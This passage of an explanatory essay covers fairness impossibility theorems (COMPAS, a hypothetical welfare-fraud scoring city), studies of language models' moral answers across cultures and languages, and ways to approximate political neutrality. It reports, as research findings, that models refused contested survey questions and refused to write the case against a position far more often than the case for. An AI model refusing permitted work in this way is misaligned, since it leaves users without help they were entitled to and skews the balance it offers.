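- Equal selection rates: the system flags the same share of each group.

Calibration and equal PPV are closely related, but a calibrated score can still produce flags that are more reliable for one group than for another. This happens if one group's flagged members mostly score just above the cut-off and the other's score far above it.

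People in different positions care about different measures. An inspector wants a flag to be equally reliable on every file. Samira, whose claim is honest, wants her chance of being wrongly flagged to be no higher than her neighbour's. Equal selection rates are the hardest to defend in general, because even a system that made no mistakes would violate them wherever base rates differed. Chouldechova thinks they suit hiring and university admissions better than the prediction of crime.

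### An equation that links the rates

She showed that four of these quantities are tied together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate and p is the group's base rate. The equation follows from the definitions of its terms. The last term, 1 − FNR, is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags. Multiplying it by the middle term, the number of false alarms for each correct flag, gives the number of false alarms per person with the outcome. The first term converts this into a rate among people without the outcome.

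In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 60% of the people the system flags have the outcome, and the system flags 60% of the people who have it.

| | 50% group | 20% group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| False alarms | 200 | 80 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

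The equation gives the same answers: 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 for the 50% group, and 0.25 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.1 for the 20% group. The flags are equally reliable in both groups and the system misses the same share of cases, yet people without the outcome are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the 50% group as in the 20% group.

A designer who wants a false positive rate of 10% in both groups has to give something else up. In the 50% group, she must cut false alarms from 200 to 50. If she still catches 300 true cases there, 86% of flags are correct, compared with 60% in the other group. If she keeps the share of correct flags at 60% in both groups, she can catch only 75 of the 50% group's 500 true cases, or 15%. She could instead equalize the false positive rates by raising the 20% group's rate to 40%, but that would produce 320 false alarms, and only 27% of flags in that group would be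 correct.

The same arithmetic accounts for much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates, which were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Suppose that, in each group, the program had been right as often when it predicted reoffending, and had missed the same share of reoffenders, as it did overall. The difference in base rates alone would still have produced false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

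Samira's city could defend itself as Northpointe did. Suppose next year's applicants resemble the old records, with 40 recorded frauds among 2,000 people from abroad and 40 among 8,000 others. The program flags 12% of applicants from abroad and 3% of the rest, which is 240 people in each group. If it catches 30 of the 40 frauds in each group, one flag in eight is correct in both. But it also flags 10.7% of the honest applicants from abroad and 2.6% of the other honest applicants. The city can therefore say that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, even though Samira runs about four times the risk of being wrongly flagged. But this defence depends on the recorded base rates. If the true rate is 5% in both groups, as the opened files suggest, the equation does not require the gap in wrongful flags.

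### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for three things:

1. The scores are calibrated in each group, and a score of 0.7 really means a 70% chance.
2. People without the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. People with the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

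They proved that no method can satisfy all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The two groups of 1,000 show why. Calibrated scores must add up to the number of people who have the outcome, so they total 500 in one group and 200 in the other. If people without the outcome average 0.2 and people with it average 0.8 in both groups, the total in the 50% group is 500 × 0.2 + 500 × 0.8 = 500, as required. In the 20% group it is 800 × 0.2 + 200 × 0.8 = 320, which is 120 too many. Calibrating the scores in that group means lowering some of them, and then its averages no longer match those of the 50% group.

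Other averages do no better. Call the average for people without the outcome x and the average for people with it y. Calibration requires

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in the 50% group, and
0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 in the 20% group.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the base rate as a score, which satisfies all three conditions but is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people.

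Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if all three conditions hold approximately, then either the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. The closer the conditions are to holding exactly, the closer the base rates must be to equal or the prediction to perfect.

The theorem also applies to human decisions, because it does not depend on how the scores are produced, and a yes-or-no decision counts as a system with two scores. If the city replaced its program with experienced inspectors who picked files by instinct, their picks would face the same limits. Letting the program see each applicant's country of birth would not remove these limits either, since the proof covers systems that know which group a person belongs to.

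One might try to create the exception by editing the training data until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes how Sariola and colleagues tried this by resampling hiring data. The usual measures then showed parity, but a comparison with data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

Selecting both groups at the same rate also forces errors when their base rates differ. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a proof by Zhao and Gordon that, under equal selection rates, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. In the example, that gap is 30 points. Even a system with perfect information that flagged 350 people in each group would miss 150 true cases in the 50% group and raise 150 false alarms in the 20% group.

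### Why no checklist is long enough

Researchers studying educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. The results above each concern a particular combination of measures, but *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves more generally that no finite list of criteria, however long, can certify that a system is fair, even when base rates are equal.

In this framework, a criterion holds if a particular average is the same for two groups. We can picture all the differences between the groups' data as a single arrow, with each criterion measuring how far the arrow points in one direction. If the criteria on a list measure only north–south and east–west, and both measurements are zero, the arrow may still point straight up. Adding a criterion for height would be enough in ordinary three-dimensional space, but the space in the proof can have infinitely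 many directions. So if the groups differ at all and every criterion on the list holds, the arrow must point in a direction that the list doesn't cover, and that direction is itself a criterion that the groups fail.

For example, the city might flag the same overall share of applicants from abroad as of other applicants, but flag young applicants from abroad far more often than other young applicants, and old applicants from abroad far less often than other old applicants. Checking by age would reveal this, but differences between districts could still cancel out in the same way.

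Smola and Smola show that adding well-chosen criteria to a list shrinks the largest difference it can miss. On the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure once the list included the best two criteria.

Under the theorem, any detectable difference between the groups' data counts as a violation, which is a very demanding standard of fairness. If the files contained surnames, and applicants from abroad tended to have longer ones, some criterion would fail even if the program ignored names. Smola and Smola write that unfairness "originates in the data, not in the algorithm", but their proof concerns differences in the data, and whether each difference is unjust is a moral question. Irregular earnings might reflect a preference for seasonal work or years of discrimination by employers, and the arrow would be the same in both cases.

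The theorem is also less of a problem for simple decisions than its title suggests. If the city only flags or pays claims, and wants to compare the two groups as wholes, it needs just a few numbers for each group: the shares of all claimants, honest claimants and fraudulent claimants that it flags. The list of criteria becomes endless when the goal is to rule out every difference in the underlying files, or at every possible score.

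### The price of approximate equality

Smola and Smola give a formula for how much selection rates must differ between two groups if a useful system has the same error rates in both. Suppose 50% of one group and 20% of the other have the outcome, and the system flags a share t of the people with the outcome and a share f of the people without it in each group. It then flags 0.5t + 0.5f of the first group and 0.2t + 0.8f of the second. The difference is 0.3 × (t − f), which is zero only if t equals f. Flags are then unrelated to the outcome, so a system that equalises both error rates and selection rates across groups with different base rates is useless.

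For systems that equalise them only roughly, the bound is

signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / base-rate gap

Here the signal is t − f within a group, ε is the gap between the groups' selection rates, and ρ is the larger of the gaps in t and f. A system that catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other people has a signal of 0.5. If the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%, a gap of 0.3, then ε and ρ must add up to at least 0.15. If the error rates are equal, ρ is zero and the selection rates are 35% and 20%, a gap of 0.15.

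Smola and Smola used three datasets to test several existing methods for removing group information from data. None exceeded the bound, and most fell well short of it, so designers using those methods gave up more accuracy or equality than they had to.

The recorded base rates in Samira's city are only 1.5 points apart, so by the formula, a program with equal error rates would flag shares of the two groups that differ by at most 1.5 points. The actual shares differ by 9 points. The city can explain that gap by insisting that flags be equally reliable for both groups, but it can't claim that the gap was mathematically unavoidable.

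Most of this work assumes two possible outcomes, such as fraud or no fraud. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends the incompatibility results to more than two outcomes and finds that equal selection rates and equal error rates can both hold under strict conditions.

### Limits on a single measure

Khoat Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that requiring equality on even one measure can lead to worse predictions overall. Than's measure is the ratio between two groups' average losses, where a loss can be any kind of error. Suppose that even the best possible rule gets 10% of one group wrong because their records contain little useful information. If both groups must have the same error rate, the rule must also get at least 10% of the other group wrong, even if it could predict them more accurately, so the overall error rate can't fall below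 10%.

Though nearly obvious once stated, this adds something because it requires neither different base rates nor a second measure. The same thing happens if the data are good but the model is too simple to capture one group's patterns. A designer can fix that with a richer model, but no model can remove real uncertainty.

Than also argues that finite training data lead to disparities even when the data are clean and a perfect rule exists, because small groups supply few examples. That is plausible, but the main bound is weaker than its description. It shows that the expected cost ratio is at least a quarter in the worst case. Equality is a ratio of one, so the bound alone doesn't rule it out.

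### Near-equality in real data

Few practitioners need rates to match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a computer to count, in steps of one percentage point, the combinations that are possible when the false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs of two groups may differ slightly. With no tolerance, there were 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. With a tolerance of 10 points, there were 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

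They then used five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and the American Community Survey. For each one, they checked whether any list of people to flag would keep all three measures nearly equal without making the flags less reliable. Of the 16 combinations of outcome and group reported in the main text, lists of every size worked in eight, lists of some sizes worked in six, and no list worked in two. The results depended on more than the size of the base-rate gap. No list worked for the Ukrainian-language exam, where the rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys, but short lists worked for diabetes, where the rates were 90% for women and 45% for men.

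Because the computer picked its lists using the real outcomes, the result proves only that a suitable list exists. A program that has to predict the outcomes might not find it. Work by Rodolfa and colleagues, which Bell and colleagues cite, provides better evidence on this point. They built models for four public-policy problems and equalised the false negative rates with hardly any loss of reliability, although the false negative rate is only one of the three measures.

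The other problem is that the gap between two rates can look small in percentage points when their ratio is large. For the groups with base rates of 50% and 20%, a much better system might be right in 90% of its flags and catch half the cases in each group. Its false positive rates would be 5.6% and 1.4%, which are within 5 points of each other, but the first is four times the second. The ratio is four for every system that equalises PPV and false negative rates between these groups, unless it makes no false alarms at all, so greater accuracy reduces the number of people harmed without changing this ratio.

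This also explains how Bell and colleagues can find so many solutions without contradicting the approximate theorem, because Kleinberg and colleagues measure the permitted error proportionally. The law sometimes uses proportional measures too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* explains that under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact.

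Dai and Xiao recommend keeping several conflicting measures and deciding how much inconsistency to accept. They argue that each measure reflects what some group of people means by fairness, so dropping one excludes that group's view. This seems right as advice about what to publish. But how much inconsistency to accept is a value judgement, just like how much weight to give a false alarm, and a city that accepts 5 points should have to explain why it didn't choose 2.

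### Are the measures requirements of fairness?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness doesn't require most of these measures. If he is right, a system that fails them can still be fair, and the theorems do not show that fair prediction is impossible.

His argument uses an example in which each person in a population is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, and the obvious method is to use the number on the label as the score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. This method seems perfectly fair, because no other method could predict better and it doesn't depend on which room a person is in.

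Now suppose one room has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while the other has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The results still differ:

| | Room with 0.75 and 0.125 coins | Room with 0.6 and 0.4 coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
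| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

Hedden tests the method against eleven criteria from the literature. It violates all of them except calibration, because one room's coins are easier to predict. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, although he accepts that violating them may be evidence that something is wrong.

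The example shows that unequal error rates can arise without unfairness. It is harder to say how much this tells us about real cases, because coins get their labels by chance and people do not get their earnings or arrest records that way. Hedden concedes this difference but answers that one clear counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not strictly necessary. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck co-wrote, which argues that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. This response seems promising because Samira has a claim to her benefit, whereas nobody in the coin example has a claim to anything.

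Calibration can require scoring people by their group. In a variation of Hedden's example, the coins carry no labels, but every coin in one room has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in the other a 30% chance. The only calibrated method is to score people by their room. If the rooms were ethnic groups, this would mean scoring people by ethnicity, which the European Court of Human Rights almost never accepts. Hedden says that if he had to give up one requirement here, he would give up blindness to group membership, but a European city could not safely do the same.

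The theorems are proven, and neither reply refutes them. Bell and colleagues show that exact equality may be unnecessary, and Hedden shows that violating a fairness measure does not prove a system unfair. Together, their arguments undermine the conclusion that every prediction must wrong somebody. But a large gap like the city's still needs an explanation.

### From predictions to consequences

Hedden separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it, and suggests that the best remedy may lie outside the algorithm. Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

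Chouldechova's paper contains a formula that makes this more precise. Suppose a flag leads to a harsh penalty and no flag to a mild one. Among people without the outcome, the average extra penalty that one group suffers is

(harsh penalty − mild penalty) × (difference in false positive rates)

If a flag in Samira's city stops payments for six weeks, honest applicants from abroad wait on average about three days longer than other honest applicants, though a few of them wait six weeks and the rest do not wait at all. The theorems restrict only the second factor in the formula, and the city controls the first. If it kept paying claimants until an inspector had finished, the difference in waiting would disappear even if the false positive rates did not change. Honest applicants from abroad would still face more inspections than other honest applicants.

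## Surveys of models' moral answers across cultures and languages

Inspectors can check a fraud score against what the applicant did, but no record can settle whether divorce is ever justifiable, and people in different countries disagree about it. Researchers therefore compare a chatbot's answers to such questions with the answers people in those countries give in surveys. A language model whose answers consistently resemble those of a few rich countries would be hard to call neutral between cultures.

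### From a survey question to a distance

The most common source is the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981. Its 2017–2020 round asked respondents to rate how justifiable 19 kinds of behaviour are, including divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes, on a scale from 1 for "never" to 10 for "always". Researchers ask a model the same questions, usually telling it to reply with only a number, and compare its answers with each country's average.

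In an invented example, a model answers 8 for divorce, while people in one country average 7 and people in another average 4. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, rescales all answers to run from 0 to 1 and squares the differences:

| | Answer | Rescaled, (answer − 1)/9 | Squared difference from the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 8 | 0.78 | |
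| First country | 7 | 0.67 | 0.012 |
| Second country | 4 | 0.33 | 0.198 |

The distance between the model and a country is the average of the squared differences over all the questions (143 in this study). For comparison, the same calculation gives a distance of 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The square roots of these distances correspond to typical gaps of about 0.9 and 2.4 points on a ten-point scale.

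Other studies report a correlation, which measures whether a model's answers rise and fall with the population's. The correlation can be high even when the answers are far apart. If a model rated every behaviour two points more justifiable than the population did, the correlation would be perfect, but the model's answers would be almost as far from the population's as Germany's are from Iran's.

### Findings from 2023 and 2024

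*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) summarises two studies from 2023 that later surveys followed. Santurkar and others gave models questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and found that the models' answers mirrored the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Durmus and others added questions from international surveys. They found that telling a model to answer as someone of a given nationality moved its answers much closer to those of people of that nationality than translating the question did.

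In 2024 Tao and others put ten survey questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map plots countries on two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. The models landed closest to the English-speaking and Protestant European countries among the 107 on the map. Tao and others attributed this to the text the models were trained on.

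Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 88 countries. Two models, one of them Arabic-focused, refused some of the questions and so had no position on the map. The other ten, including four developed in China, were all in the self-expression half. Without a position for the Arabic-focused model, the study provides little evidence on whether training for a particular culture moves a model towards it.

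### Moral attitudes, trolley problems and story morals

A model whose own moral answers lean Western could still describe other people's views accurately. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately models describe moral views in different countries. The researchers gave about 20 models sentences such as "People in Egypt believe divorce is…" and measured how much more probable each model made "always justifiable" than "never justifiable", averaging over five such pairs of phrases. They compared the results with World Values Survey averages for 55 countries and with a 2013 Pew survey of 39 countries on eight topics. OpenAI's models did not give access to these probabilities, so the researchers asked them for a rating directly, and those models' scores are not strictly comparable with the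 others.

The correlations varied widely. GPT-4o's was 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew. Google's much smaller Gemma reached 0.44 and 0.57, but Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored −0.33 and −0.60.

A correlation of 0.50 is limited evidence that a model captures moral differences between countries, because it pools topics and countries. A model that had learned only that people everywhere object more to bribery than to divorce could score well above zero. The researchers also entered "don't know" as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes countries with many such answers look stricter than they are.

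A companion study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), looked separately at differences between countries. It found a variance of 0.075 in the World Values Survey scores but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the models' versions of them, so the models greatly understated how much countries disagree. These models were small and old, but *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also found that models portrayed different countries as similar, near the middle of almost every scale.

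*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 models to make choices themselves in 460 scenarios, translated into 107 languages. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. The human answers used for comparison came from the Moral Machine, a website that collected about 40 million of them. The study used answers from the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents.

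They recorded six shares for each model: how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. The misalignment score is the straight-line distance between these six shares and the human ones:

misalignment = √(sum of the six squared differences)

A model scores 0.6 if, for example, each of its six shares differs from the human share by 24.5 percentage points, since √(6 × 0.245²) = 0.6. The maximum score is 2.45. Only three models scored below 0.6, all from Meta's Llama 3 family. GPT-4o mini did worst, largely because it made the same choice nearly every time on questions that divide people.

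English had no special advantage. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. For most models, misalignment was not significantly related to a language's number of speakers. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against inequality between languages. But the number of speakers is only a rough guide to how much text a model has learned from. Hindi has far more speakers than its share of the web would suggest.

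In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) used open-ended responses rather than fixed answers. They took summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 language-country pairs, and translated each summary into all 14 languages. Three people wrote down the moral of each story in each language, which produced 588 human morals. Seven models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. The researchers then measured how similar the morals were in meaning.

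GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 wrote story morals that resembled a typical human answer more than two people's answers in the same language resembled each other. But nearly all the models' morals varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in its moral in 12 of the 14 languages. In a separate survey with over 2,100 comparisons, readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones.

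The human data only partly support calling this a loss of cultural diversity. Similarity between people's morals averaged 0.42 across languages and was only 0.011 higher within a language, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the variety that the models lack is therefore ordinary disagreement between readers. The study also compares one model answering 14 times with many different people, and one person fluent in 14 languages might repeat herself too. Still, people in 14 countries who ask the same chatbot will get much the same lesson.

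### Does the language of the question matter?

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured models against their own arguments instead of a population's answers. The study covered 11 models from nine developers in five countries, 16 languages and 14 topics, including democracy, immigration, gender and public transport. The researchers located a "neutral point" for each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic, which they call cells.

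1. They asked the model for ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten neutral ones. On climate change, for example, the position was "environmental policies".
2. They used a separate program to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
3. They trained a simple classifier on the 20 argued passages to find how the two sides differed.
4. They scored the neutral passages on that difference, from −1 (like the model's own case against) to +1 (like its case for). The average is the neutral point.

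They did this with three programs that represent meaning, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. They then calculated how much of the variation came from each source.

| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Anything involving the choice of model | 1.4% | 12% |
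| Differences between passages in the same cell | 88.0% | |

Systematic variance is the part that depends on the model, language or topic. Language matters about five times as much as the choice of model here, but it accounts for only about 7% of all the variation. The 88% is variation between neutral passages that one model wrote in one language on one topic, in response to ten different prompts. It hardly changed when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' output, so it comes from differences between the prompts, which varied in wording, genre and the aspect of the topic they raised. A single article is therefore very weak evidence of a model's stance.

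No language leaned the same way on every topic. When asked in Arabic for a neutral article on immigration, the 11 models wrote articles that were, on average, 0.43 units closer to the case for immigration than the average across languages. When asked in English, they wrote articles 0.45 units closer to the case against. On climate change, both Arabic and English leaned slightly towards the case for. The widest gap was on democracy, where Arabic scored +0.71 and Japanese −0.96.

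Switching to another model would probably not help Samira much, because the pattern for any one model could be predicted from the other ten, with an average correlation of 0.61. But all the models received the same translated prompts, so the wording of those prompts may have contributed to the similarity.

Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that a language model translated the prompts into each language only once, leaving no second translation to compare. They found that swapping synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.16 units. That is about twice the effect of changing the model (0.09) but smaller than the effect of changing the language (0.28). A different translation would have to matter considerably more than a synonym to explain the whole language effect.

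The human check was small, with three raters covering four languages. Their ratings of individual passages correlated only weakly with the computed scores (about 0.34, compared with 0.64 between two human raters), although the averages for each topic agreed better. Ten passages are too few to score any one cell reliably, so the results hold for averages across models.

In a second test, another language model judged whether each model had helped equally with the case for and the case against. It found 14.5% of pairs uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance nearly always favoured the case for. A different judge model found only about 3% uneven on a subset of the pairs. The direction of the imbalance is better supported than its size, because the models also refused to write the case against almost three times as often as the case for. (Ratings by people on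 opposing political sides are a more direct test of even-handedness.)

Amayuelas and colleagues found no significant match on any of 11 topics between the neutral point in each language and its speakers' views in the World Values Survey. With only 16 languages, the test could have missed a modest relationship. But the study gives no reason to think that Arabic speakers, for example, get articles closer to what Arabic speakers believe, so it doesn't support defending the shifts between languages as respect for each culture.

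### How reliable are the measures?

Several recent studies have examined whether survey scores measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Changing only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. A researcher who listed "strongly agree" last might therefore conclude that a model resembled a different country.

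How a model produces its answers also affects how close they are to the American averages. Libovický found that one model from the French company Mistral was 0.022 from those averages, about the distance between two Western countries, when it explained its reasoning first and the researcher drew many varied answers. When the same model still explained its reasoning but always produced its single most probable answer, the distance was 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran.

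Nguyen and Ahmad compared this kind of noise with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences a researcher hopes to find. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 assessable combinations of model and question, or 42%. Changing the tone of the instructions to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, a distance comparable to that between countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually by a point or so.

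The noise makes it unwise to claim that one model has Dutch values and another Swedish ones. But the "signal" in this ratio is the difference between models, so the ratio can be high simply because the models are similar. A high ratio does not explain why all ten models with a position on the map fell in the same half. That shared tilt is the best-supported finding from these surveys, at least for questions in English, the only language Nguyen and Ahmad used.

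Even a stable answer may not show how a model behaves in conversation. Few people ask a chatbot to rate abortion from 1 to 10, and Libovický cites earlier work showing that forced choices can be inconsistent with what models write freely. An earlier study made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria, and reported preferences between countries. Its main findings did not hold up when Khan and colleagues let a model answer that it was indifferent. The trolley study has the same weakness, because its prompts ended mid-sentence and the model had to finish by saying whom the car should save.

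Refusals are a further problem because models tend to refuse the questions on which cultures differ most. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, one Llama model refused to answer questions about homosexuality or abortion, however they were worded. Pistilli and colleagues found that models refused more often when statements were written in or translated into English.

### What national averages hide

Suppose everyone in one country answers 5 or 6 to a survey question about divorce, while in another country half the people answer 1 and half answer 10. Both countries can average 5.5, so a model that always answers 5.5 would match both averages but resemble nobody in the second country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) is designed to address this problem by comparing models from four developers with people of different social backgrounds in 29 European countries and Israel. It also raises the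 older question of whether a survey measures the same thing in every culture, which applies even to surveys that don't involve models.

Averages also don't show how opinions are related. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured these relationships and compared them across populations. No two human populations were more than 0.95 apart. The Mistral model whose average answers were so close to Americans' was 1.62 away from them on this measure, so it did not combine opinions the way Americans do.

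### Why no population is a neutral zero

Even a model that matched a population perfectly would not be neutral. If it answered exactly as Americans do, an Iranian user would have good reason to call it partisan. A model cannot match every population when populations disagree, and matching the world average instead requires choosing how to calculate it. Suppose the world had two countries, one with 90 million people whose answers on divorce average 2 and one with 10 million whose answers average 7. The world average is 2.5 if every person counts equally and 4.5 if every country does. The same difficulty arises in Phillips-Brown's newspaper lottery, where someone had to decide whether to be neutral between candidates or between parties.

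The middle of the scale, 5.5, is no better, because it expresses a definite moral view that few people in either country hold: that divorce is justifiable about half the time. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their study's neutral point by treating it as a measure of consistency. A passage halfway between a model's case for democracy and its case against is neutral only if the two cases deserve equal weight. A model can avoid taking a position by declining to answer, unless it declines one side's requests more often than the other's.

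Some popular opinions also conflict with the commitment to non-discrimination, so a low misalignment score is not always desirable. In a country where most people say homosexuality is never justifiable, a chatbot that matched the average would say the same to a gay user. A model that matched the Moral Machine answers would reproduce whatever preference people showed for saving an executive over a homeless person. Jin and colleagues warn that their data describe what people choose, not how a system should act.

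Researchers disagree about how much a neutral model's moral answers should vary between languages. Wu and Piper are concerned that models vary too little, while Amayuelas and colleagues suggest training models to be more consistent. Both concerns are reasonable, but a developer cannot fully satisfy both. If speakers of one language average 3 on a question and speakers of another average 8, a model that gives the same answer in both languages must be at least 2.5 points away from one group's average. A model that matches both groups must give different answers in the two languages. A developer who claims that a model is neutral between cultures should say whether it is meant to answer consistently across languages or match the speakers of each.

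## Experiments on answers that opposing sides accept

Although no population's average can serve as a neutral answer, a developer can ask whether people who disagree would accept the same answer. Researchers can test this by showing chatbots' answers to people on both sides of a political dispute.

### Eight approximations of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues take from Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they give several reasons why a language model cannot be fully neutral. A moderate view is still a position, like the middle of a survey scale. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everybody shares. Nobody can fully verify it, because an answer's effects are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hard to know. They also argue that doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. This last argument seems less convincing for chatbots, since a model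 that declines to recommend a candidate may leave the stronger one ahead but did not create that lead.

They then describe eight ways to get closer to neutrality, each with a cost.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help, even when a member of a minority asks about their legal rights |
| Answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information instead of an answer | Users may be confused, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
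| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model takes a side but labels the bias | The answer can still influence people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Users get no personal advice, and every answer can share the same bias |
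| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own views | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | The model can sway even users who know about them |
| Range of systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users get contradictory answers, some models may be unsafe, and people need to know each model's leaning |

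A developer cannot use all eight at once, because uniform neutrality requires the same answer for everybody, while reflective neutrality requires a different answer for each user. Reflective neutrality is hardly neutral, because agreeing with every user is flattery, even if both sides receive it equally.

Fisher and colleagues also checked which techniques some models from 2024 and early 2025 used. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, whereas R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side about 21% of the time. The researchers made an exception for 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought a model should simply answer. GPT-4o did so in 64.6% of cases, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% and avoided the question in 16.7%. These figures are rough because GPT-4o sorted the answers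 into techniques, and a small human check found 75% agreement with its sorting.

### Maximum equal approval

A developer who chooses pluralism still has to decide which of many possible answers to give. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes letting the opposing sides judge. The idea comes from Wikipedia, whose editors aim for articles that all the main parties to a dispute can accept as a fair account of their views. Stray rejects the simpler goal of an AI that never changes anyone's mind, because such an AI would have to hide good arguments from people who had not heard them.

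*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a formal rule called maximum equal approval. Each side of an issue scores its approval of every candidate answer from 0 to 1, and the rule then works in two steps.

1. Discard any answer if another one scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier: among them, no switch can please one side more without pleasing the other less.
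2. From those that remain, choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores.

In an invented example, four answers receive these scores:

| Answer | One side | Other side | Gap | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Remains, but the gap is large |
| B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | Wins |
| C | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.33 | Remains, but the gap is large |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Discarded, because both sides prefer B |

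Without the first step, D would win because it is perfectly equal. A refusal that annoyed everyone equally would also win.

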